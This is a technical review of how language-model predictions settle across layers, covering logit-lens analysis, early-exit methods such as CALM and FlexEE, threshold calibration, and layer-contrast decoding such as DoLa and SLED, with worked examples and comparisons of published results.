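In ordinary text, when a word settles depends heavily on what kind of word it is. Gupta and colleagues use "guess-then-refine" for the shift from early guesses of common words to the final word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. The pattern was similar when they measured the last time a word entered the top rank instead of the first. An answer that is a noun will therefore usually settle later than the words around it, however reliably the model gets it right.

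These early guesses could come from the lens rather than the model. Gupta and colleagues tested this by retraining a lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. With the retrained lens, "the" was still the second most common early prediction. This makes a simple training artefact less likely, but they tested only one word in one model.

The layer at which a prediction settles also depends on the length of the answer. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a fact, a one-token answer first ranked top around layer 15. For three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token ranked top around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. "City" is easy to predict once the model has "New" and "York". Averaging the depth over the whole answer would therefore make long names look more certain than measuring only their first tokens would.

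When the models recalled a wrong fact, however, answers of several tokens did not take more layers on average than answers of one token. Gupta and colleagues suggest that recalling a wrong fact may take less effort. If so, some hallucinations would settle earlier than correct answers to similar questions, contrary to the assumption behind depth-based detectors. The researchers used another language model, Gemini 2.5, to decide which wrong outputs counted as recalled facts, so the result needs confirmation.

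The divergence measure has a further problem, because the late layers change probabilities even after the choice of word is settled. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what the model computed for later tokens, but it changed the prediction for the current token. With the logit lens, they also found that predictions began to converge on the final distribution at about the middle of the network. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next word and does not build results for further use. Most of these tests used only 10 maths problems, though the pattern was similar in other Llama and Qwen models.

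In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) tracked calibration through the layers of several open models. They found that the whole forward pass shapes it, whereas earlier research had traced it to components in the last layer. A model may therefore still be adjusting its confidence after it has settled on a word. Prediction depth would not detect that adjustment, and a divergence measure would register it as a failure to settle.

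Training may cause some of the late change in confidence. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) studied models that apply the same block of layers repeatedly, and decoded them after fewer repetitions than usual. It measured calibration by the temperature, the number the scores must be divided by to make the probabilities calibrated. A temperature of 1 means no correction is needed, and a higher one means overconfidence. In models trained with a fixed number of repetitions, the temperature was between 1.38 and 1.63 at every shortened depth and fell to about 1 only at full depth. At a temperature of 1.5, a token that scores two points above its only alternative gets a probability of 0.88 from the softmax, but the calibrated probability is 0.79.

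Models trained with a varying number of repetitions stayed near 1 throughout. So the abrupt change at the end came from the depth used in training, not from how sure the model was of a particular answer. An ordinary transformer also learns its unembedding only from the last layer's output, so the logit lens may produce a similar jump there.

### Late settling as useful effort

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, interpret late settling the opposite way. They study reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, and propose that the model does the most work on tokens that settle late. For each token, they decode every layer with the unembedding and find the first layer whose distribution has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of at most 0.5 from the last layer's. The token counts as "deep-thinking" if that layer lies at or beyond 85 percent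 of the model's depth, which means layer 31 or later in GPT-OSS-120B, an open 36-layer model from OpenAI. Their deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response.

They tested eight model configurations on four sets of hard maths and science questions, with 25 responses per question. In each of the 32 settings, they sorted the responses into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the groups' ratios with their accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.687 and was negative in two settings, so responses with a larger share of late-settling tokens tended to be right more often. The best measure based on the final probabilities averaged 0.605, and the deep-thinking ratio beat it in 20 of the 32 settings. Longer responses tended to be less accurate, with an average correlation of −0.594.

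Correlations over five groups look much stronger than correlations over single responses would. Suppose the five groups have accuracies of 50, 52, 54, 56 and 58 percent, and the ratio also rises in equal steps. The correlation is 1, but using the group to pick out correct responses gives an AUROC of only 0.53. The published correlations therefore show the direction of the relationship but not how well the ratio would work as a detector.

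The result also depends on the choice of divergence. For GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the correlation was 0.869 with the Jensen-Shannon divergence and −0.698 with the KL divergence. Chen and colleagues say this is because the KL divergence is numerically unstable when early layers spread their probability over many words. Their explanation is plausible, but this measure of effort needs more testing because the correlation changed sign.

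They also used the ratio to choose which responses to count in a vote. Taking the most common answer from many responses is a standard way to improve accuracy. From 48 responses per question, they kept the half with the highest ratio over the first 50 tokens and took a vote among those. GPT-OSS-120B scored 94.7 percent on the 2025 AIME this way, compared with 92.7 percent for a vote of all 48, and used about half the computation. The gain is less than one of the competition's 30 problems, so the reduction in computation is the more convincing result. Fifty tokens is far too early for the model to have reached an answer, so here the ratio can't be measuring certainty about the answer.

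### Can both readings hold?

Late settling can go with errors in one experiment and with accuracy in another because the two experiments measure different things. Kim and colleagues look at one answer token and measure when the model finally chose it. Chen and colleagues average over thousands of tokens, and their threshold is so loose that the settling layer often doesn't depend on when the model chose the token. Their rule mainly detects when a layer's distribution first roughly resembles the final one. Both answers in the eight-layer example would settle at layer 1 under this rule, since no divergence in the table is above 0.30.

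The ratio also depends on how much filler a response contains. Chen and colleagues found that words such as "and" and "is" often settle early, while results that follow an equals sign settle late. Suppose 200 of a response's 1,000 tokens settle late, a ratio of 20 percent. Adding 1,000 tokens of aimless text that all settle early halves the ratio to 10 percent, although the model did the original calculation the same way.

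In one of their examples, GPT-OSS-120B answered an AIME geometry problem correctly in 3,725 tokens, with a ratio of 19.0 percent, and incorrectly in 27,724 tokens, with a ratio of 13.9 percent. The correct response therefore had about 710 late-settling tokens and the wrong one about 3,850. If these tokens measure effort, the model put over five times as much effort into the wrong response. The ratio also fell when they set the model to reason for longer, even though its accuracy rose.

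Both readings can hold, but neither gives a general rule for interpreting a token that settles late. Late settling at the answer is weak evidence of an error, while a high share of late-settling tokens across a chain of reasoning may mean that the model is calculating instead of rambling. A better test would compare right and wrong responses to the same question at the same kind of token. It would also have to separate first mentions from repeats, because Chen and colleagues saw the answer "13" settle at earlier layers when it was repeated. A repeated wrong answer would presumably settle earlier too.

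It is also uncertain whether ordinary transformers use more layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues calculated the average position of a model's layers, weighting each layer by its influence on later tokens. This average did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. They tested only 20 examples per level, and they measured influence on later tokens, not the layer where the current prediction settles. Still, the average would be expected to rise somewhat if the model used more layers for harder problems.

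### Models that repeat their layers

Depth-recurrent models, also called looped models, run the same block of layers several times, so researchers can vary the depth directly. *SanSi* (2026) tested one on puzzles that take a known number of dependent steps. It counted a model as able to handle n steps if the model solved at least 75 percent of the puzzles at every length up to n. On one type of puzzle, the looped model could handle 3 steps after one loop, 6 after two and 11 after four, although its training puzzles had at most 8. An ordinary model with three times as many parameters could handle 3 steps.

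In such a model, the answer to a six-step puzzle becomes reliable only after the second loop. A monitor that treated late settling as doubt would flag correct answers to long puzzles only because those puzzles need more loops.

Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, asked why an answer can stay the same while its scores keep changing. Suppose Canberra leads Sydney by 2 points and Melbourne by 6, and the remaining steps raise only Melbourne's score, by 3. A rule that compares the size of the change with the smallest lead would treat the answer as unsettled, because 3 is more than 2. But Canberra still leads Melbourne by 3 points. On two recurrent models, Huginn-3.5B and Ouro-1.4B, accounting for which scores moved and in which direction made the estimated settling point earlier by an average of 22.5 to 34.4 percent of the total depth. The calculation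 needs the final scores, so it can explain settling only after the fact.

Luo and Yu also compared early and late answers in Huginn, which repeats its block 32 times. On 128 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 61 answers differed between step 4 and step 32. Of these, 24 went from wrong to right, 7 from right to wrong, and 30 from one wrong answer to another.

By their counts, 20 percent of the MMLU answers that differed between steps 16 and 32 ended up right, compared with 37 percent of those that were the same at both steps. This fits the idea that late means unsure. The pattern reversed on ARC, a set of school science questions, where 31 percent of the changed answers were right and 18 percent of the others. It also reverses on MMLU if the comparison starts at step 4, with 39 percent of the changed answers right and 30 percent of the others. The numbers are small, and Huginn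 got only 34 percent right on MMLU and 21 percent on ARC, where guessing would get about 25. A more accurate model might show a clearer pattern.

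## Stopping early when a middle layer is confident

Measuring prediction depth requires the last layer's output, but early exit works without it. The system decodes a middle layer, and if the prediction there is confident enough, it outputs the word and skips the remaining layers. Engineers developed early exit to save computation, but each exit also relies on a judgement that the skipped layers would not change the word. Experiments on early exit therefore show what a middle layer's confidence can predict and how reliably.

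### The exit rule

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM), gave the procedure its standard form. After layer ℓ, the system computes a confidence c(ℓ) between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold λ:

if c(ℓ) ≥ λ, output the top word at layer ℓ; otherwise run layer ℓ + 1

If no layer's confidence passes the threshold, the last layer chooses the word as usual. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the confidence is the gap between the two highest probabilities. At layer 5, Canberra has a probability of 0.71 and Sydney 0.26, so the gap is 0.45 and the system continues to the next layer. At layer 6, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.02, so the gap is 0.95 and the system outputs Canberra.

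This gap is one of three confidence measures in CALM. The second is the cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after a layer, which is 1 when both vectors point in the same direction. It needs no decoding, and a high value suggests that the layers have stopped changing the state. The third is a linear classifier that estimates from the hidden state the chance that this layer's top word matches the last layer's. Like the tuned lens, it is trained on targets from the full model.

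Schuster and colleagues tested the measures on a version of Google's T5 with eight decoder layers that they had trained to predict words from every layer. The table shows the average number of layers used per token when they let the output differ from the full model's by up to 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Confidence measure | Summarizing news | English to French | Answering from a passage |
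|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between top two probabilities | 2.62 | 1.76 | 1.03 |
| Similarity of successive hidden states | 7.97 | 2.84 | 2.00 |
| Trained classifier | 4.51 | 2.97 | 1.37 |

The gap needed the fewest layers on all three tasks, but computing it means decoding each layer, which can take more computation than stopping early saves. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, estimates that decoding once takes as much computation as 2.4 layers in Qwen2.5-7B and 9.2 layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

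On the smaller model, Kaplan tested how well different measures at layer 12 of 24 predicted whether the full model would accept the early word. Confidence decoded with a tuned-lens translator had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85, against 0.59 to 0.75 for a classifier reading the hidden state, so decoding seems to bring out information that a simple classifier misses. The top probability, the gap and the entropy performed about equally well. The similarity of neighbouring layers predicted almost nothing, with rank correlations between −0.12 and 0.11. The AUROCs measure agreement with the full model, not whether the answer was right.

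The choice of lens matters much more. When Kaplan applied the unembedding directly to layer 12, at most 1.4 percent of the top words were acceptable, compared with 61 to 78 percent with the translator.

### Setting the threshold

The usual way to choose a threshold is to compare early exits with the full model on a calibration set. Suppose 600 of 1,000 calibration tokens exit early at a threshold of 0.9, and 12 of those 600 differ from the full model's choice. The disagreement rate among early exits is 12/600, or 2 percent. Over all 1,000 tokens it is 1.2 percent, if the early exits don't affect the other 400.

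The true rate could be higher than 2 percent, because another 600 tokens would give a slightly different count. CALM handles this with a statistical test. For n independent examples with an average disagreement of Ê, the simplest version of the test computes

p = exp(−2n(δ − Ê)²)

where δ is the most disagreement the user will tolerate. A p-value of at most 0.05 certifies the threshold with 95 percent confidence. With 600 exits and a disagreement of 0.02, p is 0.34 for a tolerance of 5 percent and just under 0.05 for a tolerance of 7 percent. So this test certifies that exits disagree with the full model at most 7 percent of the time. Schuster and colleagues used a tighter bound, which needs fewer examples.

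The procedure tests thresholds from high to low in steps of 0.05, stops at the first one that fails, and uses the last one that passed. If the first threshold fails, the system runs every layer. The fixed order matters because trying many thresholds and picking the best result might select one that passed by luck. The guarantee holds only if later prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts.

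CALM compares whole outputs rather than single tokens, because tokens in a text depend on each other and small differences can accumulate. With the numbers above, a 200-token answer would have about 120 early exits. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of changing the token, the whole answer would match the full model's only 9 percent of the time. Many of the differences would be harmless, such as a change in the order of two adjectives, so CALM measures how similar the two texts are rather than requiring an exact match.

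### Agreement says nothing about truth

Suppose the 600 early tokens are all one-word answers, and the full model gets 420 of them right. Each of the 12 disagreements could turn a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so between 408 and 432 of the early answers are correct, an accuracy of 68 to 72 percent. The 2 percent disagreement rate limits how much early exit can change the accuracy, but about 30 percent of the answers are wrong with or without it.

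The bound would be the same even if the full model got every answer wrong. If a model learned "Sydney" from bad data, the calibration would count an early exit that gave that answer as a success.

A second version of CALM uses reference answers to limit how much worse the early outputs may be than the full model's. The calibration then accounts for correctness, but only relative to the full model. If the full model's error rate is 30 percent and the tolerance is 5 points, an early-exit system with an error rate of 35 percent still meets the requirement.

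An early-exit model can also agree with the full model on most tokens and still be much less accurate. Kaplan gave three models 60 arithmetic problems each, and all three answered every problem correctly when they ran in full. The early-exit versions could stop halfway through the layers if the decoded probability passed a threshold.

| Model | Full model | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
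| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 28 | 40 |

At the threshold of 0.7, 87.4 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's early words on arithmetic were acceptable, the highest share for any of the seven kinds of prompt. A word counted as acceptable if it was in the full model's nucleus, the smallest set of top words that together have 90 percent of the probability. This is a loose standard for arithmetic, because the nucleus may contain many digits when the next word is a digit.

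The average also gives every token the same weight. Kaplan's arithmetic answers had roughly 200 tokens, of which perhaps five contained the result. One early-exit system, asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, wrote a plausible introduction and then "Miles: 1000", a number that was not in the question. A wrong date in an essay would also barely change the average, and it could go unnoticed without an answer key.

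Skipping layers causes another problem. Later tokens attend to the hidden states of earlier ones at every layer, but after an exit, the states above the exit layer are missing. CALM fills them in by copying the exit layer's state upwards. Schuster and colleagues tested the effect with an ideal rule that exits at the first layer whose top word matches the last layer's. On news summaries, the ROUGE-L score (overlap with a reference summary) barely changed, from 38.32 for the full model to 38.24.

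Copying did more damage in larger models and longer texts. Bae (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms*, applied the same ideal rule to LongT5, a version of T5 for long documents. On summaries of several news articles, ROUGE-L fell from 37.62 to 29.63. So the finished text can be worse even with perfect agreement at each exit.

### False confidence in shallow layers

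A probability of 0.9 can be less reliable at a shallow layer than at a deep one. Wen and Feng (2026), in *SpecBound*, decoded every layer while a model wrote a blog post about Hawaii. At the tokens "H" and "tropical", which only deep layers predicted correctly, shallow layers gave high probabilities to wrong tokens. They suggest this happens because ordinary training corrects only the last layer's predictions. They had trained separate decoders for the middle layers, so a mismatched unembedding can't fully explain the misplaced confidence, although this is only one illustrative text.

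Their remedy divides the scores by a temperature that falls with depth:

T(ℓ) = 1 + α(1 − ℓ/L)

where L is the number of layers and α is 0.2 in their main experiments. The exit threshold is 0.55. At layer 8 of a 32-layer model the temperature is 1.15. If a wrong word leads its only rival by 3 points, its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.93, which still passes easily. The correction is stronger when many unlikely words share the remaining probability, but it mostly stops borderline exits.

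The temperature also varies less in practice than the formula would allow. The system allows exits only up to layer 10, so in a 32-layer model the temperature stays between 1.19 and 1.14. A nearly constant correction may be reasonable, since *Beyond Depth Truncation* found about the same overconfidence at every shortened depth in its fixed-depth models.

False confidence in a middle layer slows SpecBound down but doesn't change its answer. SpecBound treats the words predicted early as drafts, and the remaining layers check them in parallel before the system accepts them. The output is identical to the full model's and is produced up to 2.33 times as fast. Any hallucination by the full model therefore also appears in SpecBound's output.

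*FlexEE* (Xie, Li and Kang, 2026) used a separate threshold for each layer, set to the lowest value at which 99 percent of the exiting tokens match the last layer's top choice. On Wikipedia text, the thresholds were 0.958 at layer 8, 0.867 at layer 16, 0.747 at layer 24 and 0.450 at layer 31, so a probability of 0.8 would be enough to exit at layer 24 but not at layer 16. This method deals with false confidence more directly than a fixed temperature formula because it measures how reliable each layer is.

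FlexEE also reduces the computation needed for decoding. One layer decodes the whole vocabulary and keeps the top 30 tokens for Llama 2 models, or 80 for Llama 3. Later layers score only those candidates. Normalizing over the shorter list raises each candidate's probability. If Canberra has a probability of 0.60 over the full vocabulary and the other 29 candidates total 0.20, Canberra's probability within the list is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Xie and colleagues therefore calibrate the thresholds on the short list. The gap between the top two candidates must also pass a threshold.

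With exits allowed from layer 8, Llama2-7B used an average of 22.8 of its 32 layers. Accuracy fell from 58.8 to 57.3 percent on TriviaQA and from 42.2 to 39.3 percent on RACE, a reading test, but was the same or slightly higher on several other tasks. The maximum speedup was 1.27 times with all the model's weights on the graphics processor and 3.16 times with half of them in ordinary memory, where skipping a layer also avoids loading it. All the models had extra training to make their middle layers easier to decode, so the thresholds may not carry over to models without it.

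Middle layers can be better calibrated than the last one. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) decoded the middle layers of multilingual models with the models' own unembedding and found that confidence from these layers could match the accuracy of the final answers more closely than the last layer's confidence did. Middle-layer confidence may therefore help estimate whether an answer is correct, but it needs checking against known answers first.

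### Different questions need different thresholds

Kaplan calibrated a threshold for each of seven kinds of prompt on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could stop early at layer 14 of 28. Kaplan required 90 percent of the words produced at that layer to be acceptable to the full model.

| Kind of prompt | Calibrated threshold | Share of tokens exiting |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 0.30 | 96.4% |
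| Extracting facts from a passage | 0.62 | 66.9% |
| Customer-service replies | 0.70 | 56.8% |
| Explanations in English | 0.89 | 21.8% |
| Python code | 0.93 | 29.3% |
| Explanations in Chinese | 0.98 | 7.6% |

The seventh kind, English explanations in a fixed format, had a threshold of 0.91. If the kind of prompt isn't known in advance, a system would need the strictest threshold, 0.98, and only about half of its arithmetic tokens would then exit early. Matching the threshold to the kind of prompt raised the exit rate by up to 59 percentage points across the three models.

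The arithmetic results are a reason for caution about these savings. Calibration set the loosest threshold, 0.30, for arithmetic because the text around the numbers is formulaic and easy to predict. Yet even at the much stricter 0.7, the same model solved only 10 of 60 problems. A monitor that averages confidence over an answer could therefore give a high score to a wrong result because the wording around it is predictable.

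Bae also found that the best threshold for the CALM method differed greatly between tasks. To keep the loss in quality to about 1 percent, the best threshold was 0.1 for answering questions from a passage but 1.0 for translation, where the model almost never exited early.

Xie and colleagues were more optimistic. Their thresholds on four text datasets had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with those from Wikipedia, so they concluded that one calibration set was enough. But cosine similarity is a weak test here, because any two sets of thresholds that fall with depth in roughly the same way will score close to 1. At layer 24, the thresholds ranged from 0.644 on film reviews to 0.783 on yes-or-no questions. None of the four datasets contained arithmetic, code or Chinese, which had the most extreme thresholds in Kaplan's test.

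How much early exit can save depends on the model as well as the questions. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, let models exit when a middle layer's scores were close enough to the last layer's. This rule can't save time in practice because it needs the last layer's scores, but it gives an idea of the most that early exit could save. With at most a 5-point loss of accuracy on MMLU, Llama2-7B could skip 4.69 percent of its layers, Llama3-8B 0.18 percent and Qwen3-8B 0.10 percent.

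Wei and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that newer models have fewer redundant layers. Part of the decline may come from the lens, because they applied the unembedding directly to the middle layers. The decline also had an exception, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, at 7.26 percent. Still, an exit threshold calibrated on an older model is poor evidence about a newer model.

### Exiting early to avoid bad context

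Early exit is normally used to reproduce the full model's answer with less computation. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) instead use it to improve answers when a prompt contains misleading material, such as examples with the wrong labels. In their tests, misleading examples harmed the answer mostly in the later layers, so stopping before those layers could preserve a better answer.

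Their system exits when the probability of the top answer passes a threshold. If no layer passes, it answers the question without the context. They don't allow exits in the first half of the layers, because early layers were often confident in wrong answers. This pattern appeared in all four Llama models and all eight classification tasks they tested, so their evidence of false confidence is much broader than SpecBound's, which comes from a single text.

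The threshold comes from the same kind of statistical test as in CALM, but with a different comparison. For each calibration question, the loss is

loss = error with context and early exit − error without context

where an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. The loss is 1 if the context spoils a correct answer, −1 if it fixes a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The guarantee is that, with high probability, the average loss on new questions will be at most ε. If the model is right 70 percent of the time without context and ε is 0.05, the system should be right at least 65 percent of the time with it. This guarantee does concern truth, but only because the calibration set has correct answers.

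CALM's test needs losses between 0 and 1, so it counts every negative loss as 0, which would ignore the benefits of good context. Wynn and colleagues keep those benefits in the average by rescaling the loss to (loss + 1)/2, and ε in the same way. At an ε of 0.05, their system ran 53 percent fewer layers on the classification tasks than the version that counts negative losses as 0.

However, the average loss can be acceptable even when the system does much worse on some questions. Suppose half of 1,000 calibration questions come with helpful context and half with misleading context. Compared with using no context, the system answers 120 more questions correctly in the first half and 80 fewer in the second. The average loss is −0.04, so the threshold passes with an ε of 0.05, even though the error rate on questions with misleading context has risen by 16 percentage points. Wynn and colleagues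 acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover such subgroups, and in their tests the risk on incorrect examples alone sometimes exceeded the limit.

They also tested T5-Large on SQuAD 2.0, where some passages lack the answer to the question and contain a plausible wrong one. The system discarded misleading passages more often than helpful ones (3.0 percent versus 0.9 percent), and discarding a misleading passage improved the answer 71 percent of the time. But low confidence alone would be a poor detector of misleading context, since it missed 97 percent of the misleading passages.

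### What exit confidence is evidence of

High confidence at an exit is evidence that the remaining layers would not change the word. On Kaplan's arithmetic prompts, the share of acceptable early words rose from 32 percent in the least confident tenth to 99 percent in the most confident tenth. On English explanations, it rose from 6 to 92 percent. Exit confidence is therefore a useful forecast of the model's own output if it is calibrated for the layer, the model and the kind of question.

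A middle layer's confidence in an answer is evidence that the answer is true only to the extent that the full model is usually right on similar questions. It is even weaker evidence that the model is being honest, because a model instructed to answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital could become confident in that word at a middle layer and keep it through the final layer.

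## Contrasting layers to choose the next word

Layer contrast picks the word whose probability rises most between an earlier layer and the last. It therefore uses disagreement between layers, whereas early exit depends on a middle layer agreeing with the last one. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, Decoding by Contrasting Layers. Its premise is that later layers add factual knowledge to the prediction, so a word that becomes much more probable in those layers is more likely to be correct.

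### How DoLa works

DoLa first applies the logit lens to a set of candidate layers. In the 32-layer LLaMA-7B, the candidates are the even-numbered layers from either the lower half (0 to 14) or the upper half (16 to 30), where layer 0 is the word embedding that enters the first layer. DoLa uses a validation set to choose the half for each task. For each new token, it then picks the candidate whose distribution has the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence from the last layer's, because the prediction must have changed a lot after that layer.

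Each word v gets a score from the two distributions:

score(v) = log(q_last(v) / q_early(v))

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Since the softmax undoes the logarithm, a word's new probability is its ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State. The correct answer is Olympia, but Seattle is much better known. The last layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.45 and Olympia 0.40, and the earlier layer gives Seattle 0.50 and Olympia 0.05. The ratios are 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 for Seattle and 0.40/0.05 = 8 for Olympia. After the contrast, Olympia has a probability of 8/8.9, or about 0.90, whereas ordinary decoding would pick Seattle.

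Ratios are unreliable for very unlikely words. If Tacoma rose from 0.001 to 0.02, its ratio would be 20, higher than Olympia's. DoLa therefore applies a plausibility cut-off, discarding every word whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top word's. The cut-off here is 0.045, which removes Tacoma.

The cut-off also limits which errors DoLa can fix, because DoLa can change the answer only when the model's final prediction was already somewhat uncertain. If the last layer gives Sydney a probability of 0.95 and Canberra 0.05, the cut-off is 0.095, and DoLa discards Canberra no matter how steeply its probability rose across the layers.

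The last step applies a repetition penalty because the contrast makes the model more likely to repeat itself in long answers. If a word already in the text has a positive score, the penalty divides that score by 1.2. If Olympia had already appeared, its score would fall from 2.08 to 1.73 and its probability from 0.90 to 0.86.

### A false answer can rise late too

With the names swapped, the last layer gives Olympia 0.45 and Seattle 0.40, and the earlier layer gives Olympia 0.50 and Seattle 0.05. Ordinary decoding would correctly choose Olympia, but DoLa gives Seattle a probability of 0.90. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is true. DoLa amplifies answers whose probability rises in the late layers, so it could amplify a lie if those layers replace a correct answer with a false one.

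DoLa therefore helps only if true answers gain probability in the late layers more often than false ones. Chuang and colleagues support this by showing that predictions of names and dates keep changing in the upper layers. They ran LLaMA-7B on sentences with labelled names and recorded which even-numbered layer's predictions differed most from the last layer's. That layer was between 20 and 30 for 59 percent of the tokens in names, but for only 22 percent of other tokens.

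Gupta and colleagues found that predictions generally settle at a later layer for nouns than for words such as "the". Late settling is therefore evidence about what kind of word the model is predicting, but not about whether the word is correct, since right and wrong names are both nouns.

### Results on the first LLaMA models

The original tests used four sizes of LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model scores the best answer above every false one. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, and GSM8K has school maths problems. The table gives the percentage correct without and with DoLa.

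| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

On MC1, the 7B model gains about 54 correct answers. At the other sizes, the change ranges from ten fewer correct answers to five more, which is too small to mean much.

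When the models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share that was both true and informative by 12 to 17 points at every model size. Part of this gain came from answering more often. A fine-tuned GPT-3 judged the answers and counted "I have no comment" as truthful but uninformative. With DoLa, LLaMA-33B gave that reply to 8.2 percent of questions instead of 38.1 percent, and its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5 to 56.4 percent. For example, it had declined to comment on the effects of red shoes, but with DoLa it answered that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the judge marked false.

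Further tests by Chuang and colleagues raise doubts about whether the gains come from the path through the layers. Contrasting the last layer with the word embedding alone gave an MC1 score of 31.6 at 7B, almost as good as the full method's 32.2. At 33B it scored 31.4, better than the full method's 30.5. The embedding represents only the most recent token, with no information from the earlier context, so it can't contain an early guess at the answer.

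Choosing a layer separately for each token also seems less important than one would expect from DoLa's design. On FACTOR, which tests whether a model prefers the true continuation of a passage to three false ones, choosing layers at random lowered accuracy for the three larger models. But a single fixed layer between 2 and 10, chosen on validation data, beat DoLa's choice in seven of eight comparisons. The benefit may come mostly from subtracting a generic early prediction, regardless of how the answer changes between that early layer and the last one.

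The size of the gain also depends on how answers are scored. On MC2, the share of total probability given to true answers, LLaMA-7B rose from 40.6 to 63.8. The researchers had left out the final softmax for the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and when they applied it, half of that gain disappeared.

### Do the gains hold on newer models?

*SLED* (Zhang, Juan and colleagues, 2024) tests DoLa against its own method on a wider range of models. These are the MC1 scores for the six models trained to follow instructions.

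| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | SLED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 35.6 | 33.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 36.5 | 34.5 | 37.1 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 36.0 | 31.6 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.9 | 35.9 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 44.8 | 38.4 | 48.4 |
| Mixtral 8×7B Instruct | 37.9 | 32.2 | 41.7 |

DoLa lowered the score on all six. The test may be somewhat unfair to DoLa, since it came from a paper on a competing method and used every earlier layer as a candidate instead of the best group of layers. But on the original LLaMA models, using all the early layers changed MC1 by at most 1.6 points in either direction, so the choice of layers probably doesn't explain drops of up to 6.4 points.

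DoLa also did poorly in other tests. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), DoLa did worse than ordinary decoding on all nine benchmark scores for LLaMA3-8B. In *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025), DoLa lowered Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score from 78.7 to 76.3 percent with the lower half of the layers as candidates, and to 67.9 percent with the upper half.

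These papers also promote rival methods. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) compared existing decoding methods without adding one in *Decoding Uncertainty*, and found more mixed results. On a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on example responses, DoLa improved all seven measures of quality, raising the TriviaQA score from 53.0 to 55.7. On another version trained with human feedback, DoLa reduced the share of programming problems solved from 39.6 to 33.5 percent.

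DoLa can therefore still help some newer models, but the original gains do not carry over to them reliably. Anyone considering it for an instruction-tuned model should expect it to be about as likely to lower accuracy as to raise it, and should test it first.

### SLED: adjusting the final scores

DoLa picks one earlier layer and replaces the last layer's scores, whereas SLED (Self Logits Evolution Decoding) uses all the earlier layers and adjusts the last layer's scores.

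For each earlier layer, SLED measures how the scores changed between that layer and the last. It compares this change with the change that would have made the earlier layer certain of a particular word. The closer the two directions are, measured by cosine similarity, the more weight the word gets. Words with a negative similarity get none. Combining the weights from all the layers gives m(v), an estimate of the distribution the model should have produced. SLED then moves the final scores towards it:

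new score(v) = old score(v) − α(p(v) − m(v))

where p is the last layer's distribution and α sets the size of the step. SLED does this only for the most likely words, and effectively rules out the rest.

We can apply this to the Olympia example with a single earlier layer, an α of 1, and the logarithms of the probabilities as scores. The rise in Olympia's probability matches the direction towards certainty in Olympia, and Seattle gets no weight, so m is 1 for Olympia and 0 for Seattle. Seattle's score falls by 0.45 and Olympia's rises by 0.60. SLED raises Olympia's probability to 0.72, less than the 0.90 it reaches under DoLa. But if we swap the names, SLED raises Seattle's probability to 0.72 for the same reason.

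Zhang and colleagues illustrate SLED with a problem about overtime paid at 1.2 times a $10 hourly rate. For five hours of overtime, Llama 2 7B Chat wrote "5 x $10 = $50", leaving out the 1.2. With SLED, it wrote a multiplication sign after the 10 instead of an equals sign and reached the correct $60. In *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) attribute a similar correction to the many middle layers that predict the multiplication sign.

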